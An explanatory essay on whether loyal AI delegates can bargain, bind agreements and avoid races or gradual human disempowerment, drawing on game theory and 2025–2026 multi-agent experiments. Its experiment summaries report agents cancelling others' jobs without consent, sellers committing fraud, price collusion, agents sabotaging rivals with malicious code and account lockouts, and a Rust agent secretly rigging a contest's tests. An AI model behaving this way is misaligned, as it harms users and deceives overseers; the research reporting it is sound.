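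He put the point to Greenblatt by imagining someone who asks a wise and harmless AI for advice. The AI politely agrees that society is on course to disempower people and that massive government reform is needed. It then says it cannot help bring about that reform, because this would break the law and government-aligned systems are overseeing it, and offers some mental health advice. The scene is a joke, but the AI in it closely resembles the personal advocates Krier designed, which serve the user only within limits set by the law and the company that provides them.

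*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the most powerful AI systems are likely to come from states that want more international influence, because states that don't prioritize power will lose ground to those that do. The result could be catastrophic even if the systems are aligned. Critch makes the same argument about companies, and both versions face the same doubt about how large an advantage ruthlessness gives.

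Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, disputed much of this in rough notes on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He thought the most convincing versions of the danger depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. He could not see how the leaders of the biggest states and AI companies would also lose control, since truthful, superintelligent assistants would tell them what was coming and the leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guessed that everybody losing power even though alignment was solved was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

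Davidson also argued that handing decisions to AI is not always a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could do better. By handling complicated problems the way people would want, it could increase their effective control over what happens, much as a good lawyer gives a client more control over a court case. He thought refusing to hand decisions to such an AI could be a grave mistake. He also expected people to stay rich without wages, because they would own the machines or could tax them.

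Kulveit answered by asking whom the government's AI would obey. If it serves the American state in general, officials will approve decisions that they no longer really make, and no human principal has much power. If it serves a particular person, such as the president, the United States has moved from a republic towards a personal dictatorship, which its institutions and citizens would resist. Davidson replied that officials would surely see themselves losing power and change the AI's goals. And an AI that was truly loyal to the state would have to pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

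Kulveit did not expect formal power to remain effective. His example was HM Revenue & Customs, Britain's tax authority, which descends from customs collectors dating back to about the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in what the collectors charged and could spend the proceeds. The office still carries the king's title, but he no longer has such control. By analogy, people might on paper collect income from an AI economy but have little influence over it.

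Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Parliament had Charles I beheaded, James II lost his throne to a rival who accepted limits on royal power, and the monarchs who later gave way peacefully knew what had happened to those who refused. The commenter thought the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of others. Kings also lost their power to other people, which fits Davidson's prediction of a shift in power among humans better than it fits a loss of power by all humans. Kulveit's example does show that someone can keep a title after losing the control that came with it.

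Ownership might be a similar kind of title. In the same discussion, one reply pointed out that people who lose their savings can recover if they can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments, they would all be in the pensioner's position and depend on the state to protect what they owned.

### Which disagreements are about words

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher LaCroix (2026) uses "alignment" more broadly than anyone in this dispute. He says an alignment problem can arise whenever an AI and its principal have different objectives or one knows something the other does not. Critch's board creates the second kind of problem when it cancels the check-ins, even if its executive shares all its goals. LaCroix also counts the people an AI affects as possible principals,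 so a system that serves its owner perfectly at its neighbours' expense is misaligned. By this definition, nearly every failure in the critics' stories is a failure of alignment. But LaCroix concludes that engineering alone cannot solve such problems and that institutions have to manage them continually, which is close to what Critch recommends.

Whether to call the automated executive misaligned is therefore a choice of words that doesn't determine how to prevent the disaster. The same is true of part of Davidson's exchange with a critic, who described leaders accepting a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. Davidson said this involved misaligned AI, because the leaders could have handed over to a system that represented their interests. The critic disagreed, because the leaders had chosen the bargain under pressure.

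Kulveit tried to remove the ambiguity by stating a definition. An aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and when those wants conflict it resolves the conflict in a way that is not egregiously bad. He thought that gradual disempowerment could happen with AI that met this standard. Davidson accepted the definition and disagreed, saying that such AI would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power for itself. (He also expected people to be able to deal with the gradual kind of problem as it emerged.)

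They disagreed even when they used the same definition, so their remaining dispute was empirical. It was about how much speed a company or state loses by keeping people in charge, and how much of that loss a loyal AI can remove. It was also about whether AI advisers would foresee a slow disaster, and whether the people who formally control an institution could still redirect its AI once they had been warned.

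## Whether AI delegates find the good deals

An adviser that foresees a disaster and warns its principal still has to find an agreement that would prevent it. Christiano conceded that a loyal AI is not necessarily good at bargaining, but his side expected the skill to come with general ability. Since late 2025, researchers have been testing this by having AI agents trade books, share budgets, schedule appointments and set prices. The stakes are far lower than in an arms race, but in most of these tests the researchers know the best available outcome, which nobody knows for a real treaty.

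### Learning what the owner wants

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six of its offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude, the company's AI model, what they liked to read. An agent running on Claude then negotiated trades for each employee with other people's agents on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

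The participants also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could check how well each agent represented its owner. A typical agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs of books. Anthropic thought this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is closer to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing than to full agreement.

Suppose two agents swap their owners' books because each judges that its owner would prefer the other owner's book. If each judgement independently has a 61 per cent chance of being right, both owners gain in about 37 per cent of such swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48 per cent, and both lose in 15 per cent. The harm is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since an agent is most likely to be wrong when its owner likes the two books about equally. But a swap can go wrong this way even if both agents are loyal and good at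 haggling.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well once they were on the trading floor. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. An owner who wants a tougher negotiator would therefore probably gain more from a better model than from sterner instructions. Neither would help much with tastes and circumstances the owner hasn't stated. In an earlier Anthropic trial, *Project Deal* (2026), one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

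Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make it easier to find out what people want, and five minutes is a small amount of anyone's time. Krier's advocates would learn much more from long conversations, but those take up the owner's time, which is one of the transaction costs the agents are supposed to reduce.

*Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), a study of AI agents in several kinds of trade, separates "value discovery", which means spotting a trade that creates a gain, from "value capture", which means securing a larger part of that gain. Exact information about the other side can help with both. If a seller would accept anything over $30 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay anything under $50, agents who know both limits can see at once that a deal is possible. But they also know how far they can push, so the seller's agent may hold out for $49 while the buyer's refuses to go above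 $31. Agents with only a rough idea of each other's limits might have settled on $40.

### Finding someone to trade with

The agents on Project Swap's trading floors could at least find one another, but in Imas and Krishnan's barter experiment, most trades in the larger groups failed until the researchers added an exchange that used money. The experiment was meant to test whether AI agents needed money. People use money partly because nobody can keep track of what everyone else has and wants, and agents with more patience and computing power than people might have managed without it.

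The agents could not find the good deals, even though the test gave them plenty of time and each wanted only one good. Imas and Krishnan suspect that deals among several parties at once would be harder still, and that the difficulty would grow as the factorial of the number of agents. Going from 8 agents to 12 would then multiply the work by 11,880, while the work of searching through pairs would only slightly more than double. Real agents would not need to check every combination, but the optimistic argument depends on this kind of search because treaties and coalitions are deals among many parties.

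The exchange made the problem almost trivial. In the run with eight agents, the hub received 23 messages and sent 23. The agents found partners, but prices never changed, so the run did not test whether they could work out what anything was worth. Imas and Krishnan also assumed an exchange that worked smoothly, while real ones must handle unequal computing power, several currencies and traders who run short of cash. They expect an economy of agents to need institutions such as reputation systems, proof of identity and a way to settle payments, and think people will have to design at least some of these from the top down.

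*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft, in which agents that shop for customers deal with agents that sell for businesses. The leading models of October 2025 came close to the best possible total welfare, but only under ideal search conditions, and the results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a good offer.

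An agent that accepts the first offer can still be aligned by Christiano's definition. The models in that test are more than a year old, and later ones may be less hasty. But more patience with the offers that arrive would not fix the separate problem of an agent never seeing the best restaurant.

### One agent each or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams of agents that each served one user with a single agent that served all the users. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios. In some, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers' agents competed to get code changes into a software release, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, or users' agents put together a group meal order or a shared booking.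 The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

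Each group-order or booking scenario included one particular request, such as a user's wish to have only a side dish. The single agent met this request about twice as often as the teams did.

Many agents on the computing budget did nothing. As the group grew from four users to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The GPT agents and Alibaba's Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

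The score adds up the value of everyone's work, so cancelling a trivial job to make room for an urgent one raises it. The person whose job is cancelled is worse off, and a loyal agent has no reason to agree unless someone makes up the loss. Part of the gap between the single agent and the team may therefore come from the agents' loyalty rather than from a failure to spot deals that would have suited everyone.

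The clinic is harder to explain that way, because an agent that fails to get its patient seen in time has let down its own principal. In the scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80 per cent of the cases that Opus 5's team missed, but no agent acted on them. Opus 5's agents mostly booked the patient for a later day to avoid displacing a routine appointment. They succeeded 81 per cent of the time when they could not message one another, and about 70 per cent of the time when they could.

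Better instructions made a large difference. Paliskara and colleagues told every clinic agent not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on facts that came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success for Opus 5 rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84. In the software release, agents that knew the release manager's order of priority reached about 97 per cent of the best possible value. For group orders, they had the platform refuse an order until the agent had read its messages. This fixed more failed orders than rerunning them did.

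These fixes took little effort, and they suggest that much of the failure came from a lack of rules more than a lack of ability. But the people who wrote the rules could see the whole problem and had the authority to impose an answer. Two states in an arms race have no one in that position, so their delegates would first have to agree on the order of priority, which is the regress that Torges described.

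Loyalty can also prevent good deals when one side knows more than the other. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI agents traded services like car repairs, where the seller is an expert and the customer can't easily tell whether the work was necessary. Human sellers in such experiments cheat some of the time. The AI sellers cheated nearly always or almost never, depending on their objective. Fraud was often close to universal when they were told to serve their own interests or had no stated objective. The market was by far the most efficient when sellers were told to care about other people's outcomes as well as their own.

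The customers usually kept more of the gains than they would have in a human market, because competition pushed prices to between 2.7 and 4.7 points in most cases, against 5.2 to 5.8 in a comparable experiment with people. But letting customers verify what service they had received reliably improved the human markets and not the AI ones. A mechanic who wants to be honest can tell a loyal agent to be honest, but one who doesn't care may get an agent that cheats more consistently than the mechanic would have.

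### Deals at other people's expense

Agents can also be very good at finding a deal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which three to eight Claude agents played a pricing game. Each agent sold goods bought at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Sellers in such a game normally undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents could talk privately, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

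The agents saw that a price war was hurting all of them and bargained their way out of it with almost no effort. This is how the optimistic argument is supposed to work if only the sellers count, but the customers were not part of the deal.

Suppose three sellers buy a product for $10 a unit. If they compete, they charge $11, sell to 100 customers, and make $100 between them. If they collude and charge $15, only 60 customers buy, and the sellers make $300. Those 60 customers pay $240 more in total. The other 40 go without, and if their valuations are spread evenly between $11 and $15, they lose $80 in total. The sellers gain $200 and the customers lose $320, so the deal is a Pareto improvement for the sellers but leaves sellers and customers together $120 worse off.

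Cartels among human firms often break down because members struggle to agree on a price and to notice cheating. These difficulties are transaction costs, which AI lowers for cartels as well as for treaties. In Krier's scheme, customers would have agents too and could form a coalition against the sellers. But each customer would still gain by letting the others bargain, as the factory's neighbours did. Deals within Critch's production web also benefit the companies that make them but eventually ruin everyone else.

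### Copies of one model

Anthropic also found that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one run, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could communicate, they all settled on one strategy and then all defected at once, which badly hurt their scores. When agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with up to 30 requests a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had only 117 jobs accepted.

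This resembles the tragedy of the commons, which Kosoy named as a case where loyalty might not be enough. She hoped agents would recognise one another as conditional cooperators. Similarity should help with that, since an agent that knows its rival will make the same choice has a good reason to cooperate. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma were similar enough for this and could talk, but they still defected together. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

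The worst behaviour came from agents with incompatible orders. Researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Over the next four hours, they shut down one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival programs and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Every model that Anthropic tested did this.

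How the fights ended depended on the model. Across 120 runs each, fights between agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, a stronger model, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent first locked the others out and later reversed it. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, cleaned up their code and asked a human to step in.

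A few Mythos 5 groups settled the dispute themselves by holding a contest to see which programming language made the software run best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and privately noted that the others must not realise it was picking them for that reason. It won, and the losers gave up what their own users had asked for. The contest stopped a destructive fight, as a good deal should, but two of the three users had not authorised their agents to concede.

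### What better models would still have to ask

Duvenaud thought the crux was whether collective problems get easier as everyone gets smarter. Some evidence suggests they do. Anthropic gave groups of four AI agents a choice, such as which person to hire, and divided the facts so that the ones all four knew pointed to the wrong answer. A group could choose correctly only if members shared what they alone knew and the others took it seriously. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 runs, while groups of other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Mythos 5 also coped much better than the other models with a source that sometimes lied.

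Progress was less even when swarms of agents built a computer game together. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 agents kept producing conflicting work that they then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos preview agents avoided conflicts largely by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their work accepted, but they fell idle when sixteen of them had to share a computing budget.

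*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tested AI agents in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on the answer to a question, so the price pools what the traders know. Teams with higher scores on an index of intelligence did better. Letting the agents talk or giving them information about past play barely improved the accuracy of the price.

Anthropic concluded that "Coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level." Its results support the optimists slightly more than that conclusion suggests, because the strongest model was the best at sharing facts and ending fights, though the gains were uneven. A test on models from 2025 or early 2026 is weak evidence that much stronger ones will fail in the same way, and the first-proposal bias and the abandoned code look like faults that developers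 can fix.

A stronger model would only partly make up for missing information about the principal. It would guess better from the same five-minute chat and ask more useful questions, but it could not know about a snowboard that nobody had mentioned. Access to the principal's messages and purchases would help, but the principal would have to accept the loss of privacy and the risk that the other side learned how far it could push them.

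The problem grows with the size of the deal. A treaty with 20 clauses, each with two possible versions, can be written in more than a million ways. No leader can rank them all, so a delegate has to infer most of the ranking from a few answers. In Project Swap, there was a right answer to check against, because each person could rank the ten books. But a government's ministers may disagree about which version of a treaty they prefer, and some may not know until they see the alternatives.

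In the race between states A and B, a delegate most needs to learn how much its leaders fear a catastrophe, because that determines whether inspections alone could get both states to keep a treaty. A delegate that overestimated its leaders' fear could negotiate a well-designed inspection treaty that they would then have strong reason to break.

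## Whether agreements between AI delegates can bind

Two delegates can find a good deal and still lose it because neither side trusts the other to keep its word. In the race between states A and B, joint restraint gives each state 3 points and joint racing gives each 1, but each state gains a point by breaking an agreement, whatever its rival does. If racing also brought a guaranteed penalty of 2 points, each state would do better by keeping the agreement.

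| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by racing. With the penalty, holding back is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Any penalty above 1 point has this effect if it is certain to be imposed. If inspectors would catch a cheat only one time in five, the penalty has to exceed 5 points, which is more than a state can gain by racing while the other holds back.

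If two companies write a penalty into a contract, a court can collect it, but no court can collect one from a great power. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses a proposal that Jon Hovi and his collaborators made for environmental treaties, in which each country would put a large sum in escrow when it signed and lose the money if it broke the treaty. Assadi thinks peace treaties could work the same way in principle. In the race, each state would deposit something worth more than 1 point with a third party, which would have to withstand pressure from a great power that wanted its deposit back. If the forfeited deposit went to the other state, that state would have a reason to make false accusations.

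### What an enforced contract is worth to AI agents

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in a game whose software enforces any contract they sign. Two players cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares, and entering a square uses up a chip of its colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each has 2 green chips for the neutral squares. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own score.

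Agents could promise to pay for one of the other player's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep the promise. On some boards, one player controlled the squares next to the goal and stopped needing the other once its own route was secure. Without a contract, players in that position broke about 30 per cent of their promises at those squares.

In other versions of the game, the agents had eight turns to negotiate a contract before anyone moved. One kind of contract was code that listed the squares each agent would pay for and moved the chips automatically. Another kind left the deal in ordinary language, and a separate AI model reread the negotiation at every move to decide whether the deal covered that move. A points contract let agents promise each other part of the 20 points for finishing. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba each played against a copy of itself on 80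 boards.

| Contract | Share of the best possible joint score | Games in which both players finished | Unenforced promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Squares, in code | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Points, in code | 78% | 62% | 30% |

Only the coded contract about squares made much difference. Under it, the agents relied on 38 per cent fewer promises, but they were no more honest, since they broke nearly as many of the remaining ones as before.

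The ordinary-language contract did worst on boards where each player needed two of the other's chips. Both players finished in 46 per cent of those games, against 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with the coded one. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, so the agents still had to trade for the rest. Agents with an ordinary-language contract often refused to trade, saying that they already had a deal. The AI judge made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, too few to explain the gap.

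Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which players swapped chips immediately, so they had no promises to keep. In that version, the coded contract raised the joint score only from 81 to 84 per cent. Most of the contract's value seems to have come from making delayed promises reliable.

On half the boards, one player could finish alone and the other could not. The coded contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Deals that helped both were possible. A player who finishes alone by the shortest route scores 70, but if the weaker player pays for two of the stronger one's moves and gets one paid in return, the stronger player scores 75 and the weaker 65. Yet only 6 per cent of these games with the coded contract left both players better off than they could have been alone. The researchers suspect that the models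 did not notice the new routes a contract opened up. These were not the strongest models of 2026, and most played each board only once, so better agents may get more from the same contracts. But the game software collected every payment, and rival states have no equivalent.

### Promises between states when power is shifting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One reason is that states hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. But wars can start even when both sides know everything about each other, because neither can commit to keeping a peaceful bargain.

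Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both walk away than fight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Krier relies on reputation to secure small deals, but the same problem limits how far it can secure large ones.

If striking first is a big enough advantage, no division of the prize will keep the peace. Suppose that whichever state attacks first wins 70 per cent of the time, and that each side loses the equivalent of 15 per cent of the prize by fighting. Each state then needs at least 55 per cent of the prize to accept peace, and there isn't enough for both. Fearon thought this case was rare, and that first-strike advantages more often leave less room for a deal.

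He considered shifts in power more important. Suppose A and B share a territory worth 1 point a year, and each values next year's points at 90 per cent of this year's, so owning it for ever is worth 10. A has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 per cent chance from next year on. Each side loses 1 point by fighting. If they fight now, each expects 5 points minus 1, or 4. If they split the territory equally for ever, each gets 5, so both prefer the split to fighting now.

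But next year A can demand 90 per cent. By then B would expect only 1 point from a war, and a tenth of the territory for ever is also worth 1, so B gives in. Even if A hands over the whole territory for this one year, B's total comes to 1 plus 0.9, or 1.9 points. B does better to attack now. In general, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is the cost of war to B, and δ is how much B values next year compared with this one. In the example the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01.

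B attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, though nobody is mistaken or especially greedy. Fearon thinks German leaders took such risks in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to become much stronger. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to superintelligence, arguing that a country that develops it alone is more likely than not to gain an advantage that the rest of the world cannot overcome. That country could then ignore every treaty it had signed, and could presumably take back any deposit it had left in escrow. Its rivals might therefore attack beforehand, even if they would happily accept a share of the new wealth in return for peace. Loyal advisers would not remove this danger,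 because if B's adviser accurately reports that A will soon be free to break its promises, it may also advise B to attack.

Powell (2006) argued that the commitment problems Fearon described share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. That suggests slowing or reversing the shift as a remedy. Fearon noted that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, and that European powers sometimes accepted "compensation" for a rival's gains for this reason. A country leading in AI could do something similar by sharing chips or models with the country behind. It would have to do so while still ahead, when its leaders would least want to.

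### Rulers who cannot bind themselves

The same problem arises inside a country. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2002) asked why rulers don't choose the policies that make their society richest and take a share of the gains. He answered that the state enforces contracts, so no one can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state.

Suppose a king owns a trading monopoly that earns him 10 a year and costs his subjects 30. They could pay him 15 a year to abolish it, and everyone would be better off. But the subjects worry that the king will take their money and bring the monopoly back. If he gives up the power to do that, he has to worry that they will stop paying. Neither side can bind itself to keep its promise, so the monopoly stays.

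Acemoglu allows that reputation can partly replace enforcement, because a ruler who seizes everything today will have less to tax tomorrow. In his model, a ruler sometimes keeps an agreement only if taxes hold investment down, since a richer country is more tempting to loot. Rulers would have less reason for restraint in the kind of state Kulveit and colleagues fear, which is funded by AI profits instead of its people's work.

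Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (*The Political Coase Theorem*) found in laboratory experiments that giving people more ways to commit themselves led to better results for the group, including when one player had more of these options than the other.

Krier raises Acemoglu's objection against his own scheme. Krier's general remedy for abuses of power is to make them visible. In one example, a billionaire wants to close a public beach for a party, and the billionaire's agent has to make a publicly auditable offer to each person who would lose access. The billionaire could still bribe an official in secret, but automated audits that look for patterns of corruption make this riskier.

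A penalty deters cheating in the race only if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating. Auditing raises that chance, and prosecutors can then punish the billionaire. But a ruler who controls the prosecutors may face no penalty, in which case even certain detection would not deter cheating. Audits help more where voters, judges or officials can punish a ruler, because public proof lets each of them know that the others know too. Krier's remedy strengthens existing checks on rulers, so it does much less for a country that has none.

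### Programs that read each other's code

AI delegates might not need an outside enforcer if each could see how the other makes its decisions. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before acting. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

This is a strict version of Kosoy's conditional cooperator. If A and B both submit it in the race, both hold back, and if B secretly switches to a program that races, A's program races too. Neither state gains by changing its program, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Cooperation is then rational even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where ordinary promises would not make it so.

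Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain almost any bargain that gives each player at least what it could guarantee by itself. In the race, that minimum is 1 point. Programs could therefore hold the states to mutual restraint, but also to an arrangement in which A races alone half the time, for an average of 3.5 points for A and 1.5 for B. The states would still have to agree on which arrangement to write into the code.

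Requiring an exact copy is fragile because an extra space in one program would end cooperation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, designed programs that use logic instead. The simplest of them searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate even if different people wrote them differently, and such a program never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

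Programs can also simulate each other. In a design by Caspar Oesterheld, a program cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other for ever. If it is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends this design to a wider range of bargains, but proves that simulation cannot reach all the bargains in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

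All of this assumes that the code a state shows its rival is the code it runs, and that this code controls what the state does. Even inspecting the right code may not be enough. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write nuclear inspection code that cheated but looked honest to expert judges. The winning program changed how many bytes of a measurement it analysed, so that an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used the trick to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

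A large AI model would be harder to check than a short program. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and Assadi doubts that an AI built this way would understand its own workings much better than people understand their brains. Better tools for interpreting models would help, but both sides would have to trust those tools too.

### Merging goals

Two AIs could also merge instead of relying on an agreement. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, started from two companies that want to work together. Trading requires them to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, while merging avoids much of that but lets managers put their own interests first. Dai thought AIs could avoid both problems by building a new AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and assets. Each would have to check the new AI only while they were building it, which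 Dai expected to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs.

A merged AI's choice depends on how it weights each state's points. In the race, it would choose joint restraint if it counted both states' points equally. If it gave A's points a weight of 80 per cent, it would value joint restraint at 3 and A racing alone at 3.2, so it would have A race while B held back and got nothing. B's delegate should therefore refuse any weight for A above 75 per cent.

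The handover is also risky, because a party that transfers its assets first is at the mercy of one that hasn't. Transferring them in small instalments would limit the damage, but a missile force or the plans for a superintelligence may be hard to divide. Dai suggested that minds unable to merge could change their own goals to match, with a trusted third party checking that they did. Dai saw that this fails when only two groups are left, because no third party remains. Two rival superpowers would have this problem from the start.

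In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai pointed out that if people can shut an AI down or change how it works, it seemingly can't merge with an AI they don't control in the same way. Dai concluded that keeping AIs under human control for safety might make them less competitive, because they would be worse at coordinating.

The conflict also affects ordinary promises. Suppose B's government approves a treaty in March, and in November a new government wants to race. A delegate that tries to do what its principal wants will help the new government race. A's delegate can foresee this, so it has little reason to rely on the treaty. B could instead order its delegate in March to refuse any later order to race. A's delegate would then have more reason to rely on the treaty, but B would have an AI that disobeys its own government.

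People already limit their own future choices through constitutions and independent central banks, though they keep ways of undoing those limits. States could do the same by requiring both governments' consent before either delegate can drop a treaty. Intent alignment does not provide this kind of commitment, and a delegate that always follows its principal's latest wishes cannot provide it.

### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

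Sometimes nobody wants to go first. An assurance contract can help, because signers owe nothing unless enough people sign. The factory's neighbours, who each value clean air at $500, could each agree to pay $450 on the condition that all 10,000 sign. A single refusal would cancel the deal, so no one could get clean air at the others' expense.

But if signing takes a dollar's worth of time, residents who expect someone else to refuse won't sign. A "dominant" assurance contract deals with this by paying the signers if the contract fails. If the organiser offers $5 each, a resident gains $49 by signing when everyone else signs, $4 by signing when someone else doesn't, and nothing by refusing. If all 10,000 sign, the organiser collects $4.5 million, pays the factory its $4 million and keeps $500,000.

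One eccentric neighbour can still block the deal by refusing to sign. Lowering the requirement to 9,000 signatures solves that, but then everyone would like to be among the 1,000 who don't pay. If all 10,000 must sign and only 9,999 do, the organiser may also be tempted to go ahead anyway, because the payments would come to almost $4.5 million and the deal would be very profitable. Residents who expect this have a reason not to sign. AI could help by running the contract under a fixed rule that the organiser can't waive. Someone would also have to verify that each signature belongs to a real resident, because an AI can easily invent thousands of fake ones.

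In an arms race, an assurance contract would protect a state from being the only one to pause. That might be enough in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each state would still gain by breaking the contract once it took effect.

### Monitors and arbitrators

Most agreements therefore still need someone to check whether the parties are keeping them. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes six tools that AI could make practical. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI.

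In one sketch of confidential monitoring, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. A state might use this to show a rival that it was not training a forbidden model, without revealing its other secrets. The auditor reads all the state's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. Both sides get a report with the auditor's answers and how confident it is that nobody tampered with the evidence. The auditor's servers then delete the data.

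The inspected state must be sure that the auditor won't leak its secrets, and its rival must be sure that the auditor saw everything. A state could forge its records or hide a second laboratory. Forethought considers such an auditor one of the harder tools to build, and suggests developing systems that try to detect whether they are in a fake environment. More ambitious versions might use hardware that can prove what software it is running, or robots that visit offices and interview staff.

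The auditor does not have to be perfect. Suppose the penalty for racing is 3 points, and the auditor catches 60 per cent of violations but wrongly accuses an honest state 10 per cent of the time. A state then loses an average of 1.8 points in penalties if it races and 0.3 if it doesn't. The difference of 1.5 is more than the 1 point a state gains by racing, so the treaty holds. If the auditor catches only 30 per cent of violations, the difference falls to 0.6 and the treaty fails.

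Monitoring can't help when a state becomes strong enough to break the treaty openly. It can also backfire. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that a state that learns how far ahead its rival is may be more inclined to attack. Openness can also hurt the weaker side in bargaining. When Wyse and colleagues let copies of GPT-4.1 see each other's positions, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points from the points contract, compared with 5.1 when the positions were hidden. Weaker parties therefore have good reason to insist that monitoring stays confidential.

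Arbitration settles disputes about what an agreement requires. In Forethought's sketch, an AI arbitrator reads the contract in advance and checks its interpretation with both parties. If they later disagree, it gathers documents, hears each side, explains its decision and releases money from escrow. The loser can pay a small fee for a deeper AI review, pay more to involve human auditors, or, as a last resort, go to court.

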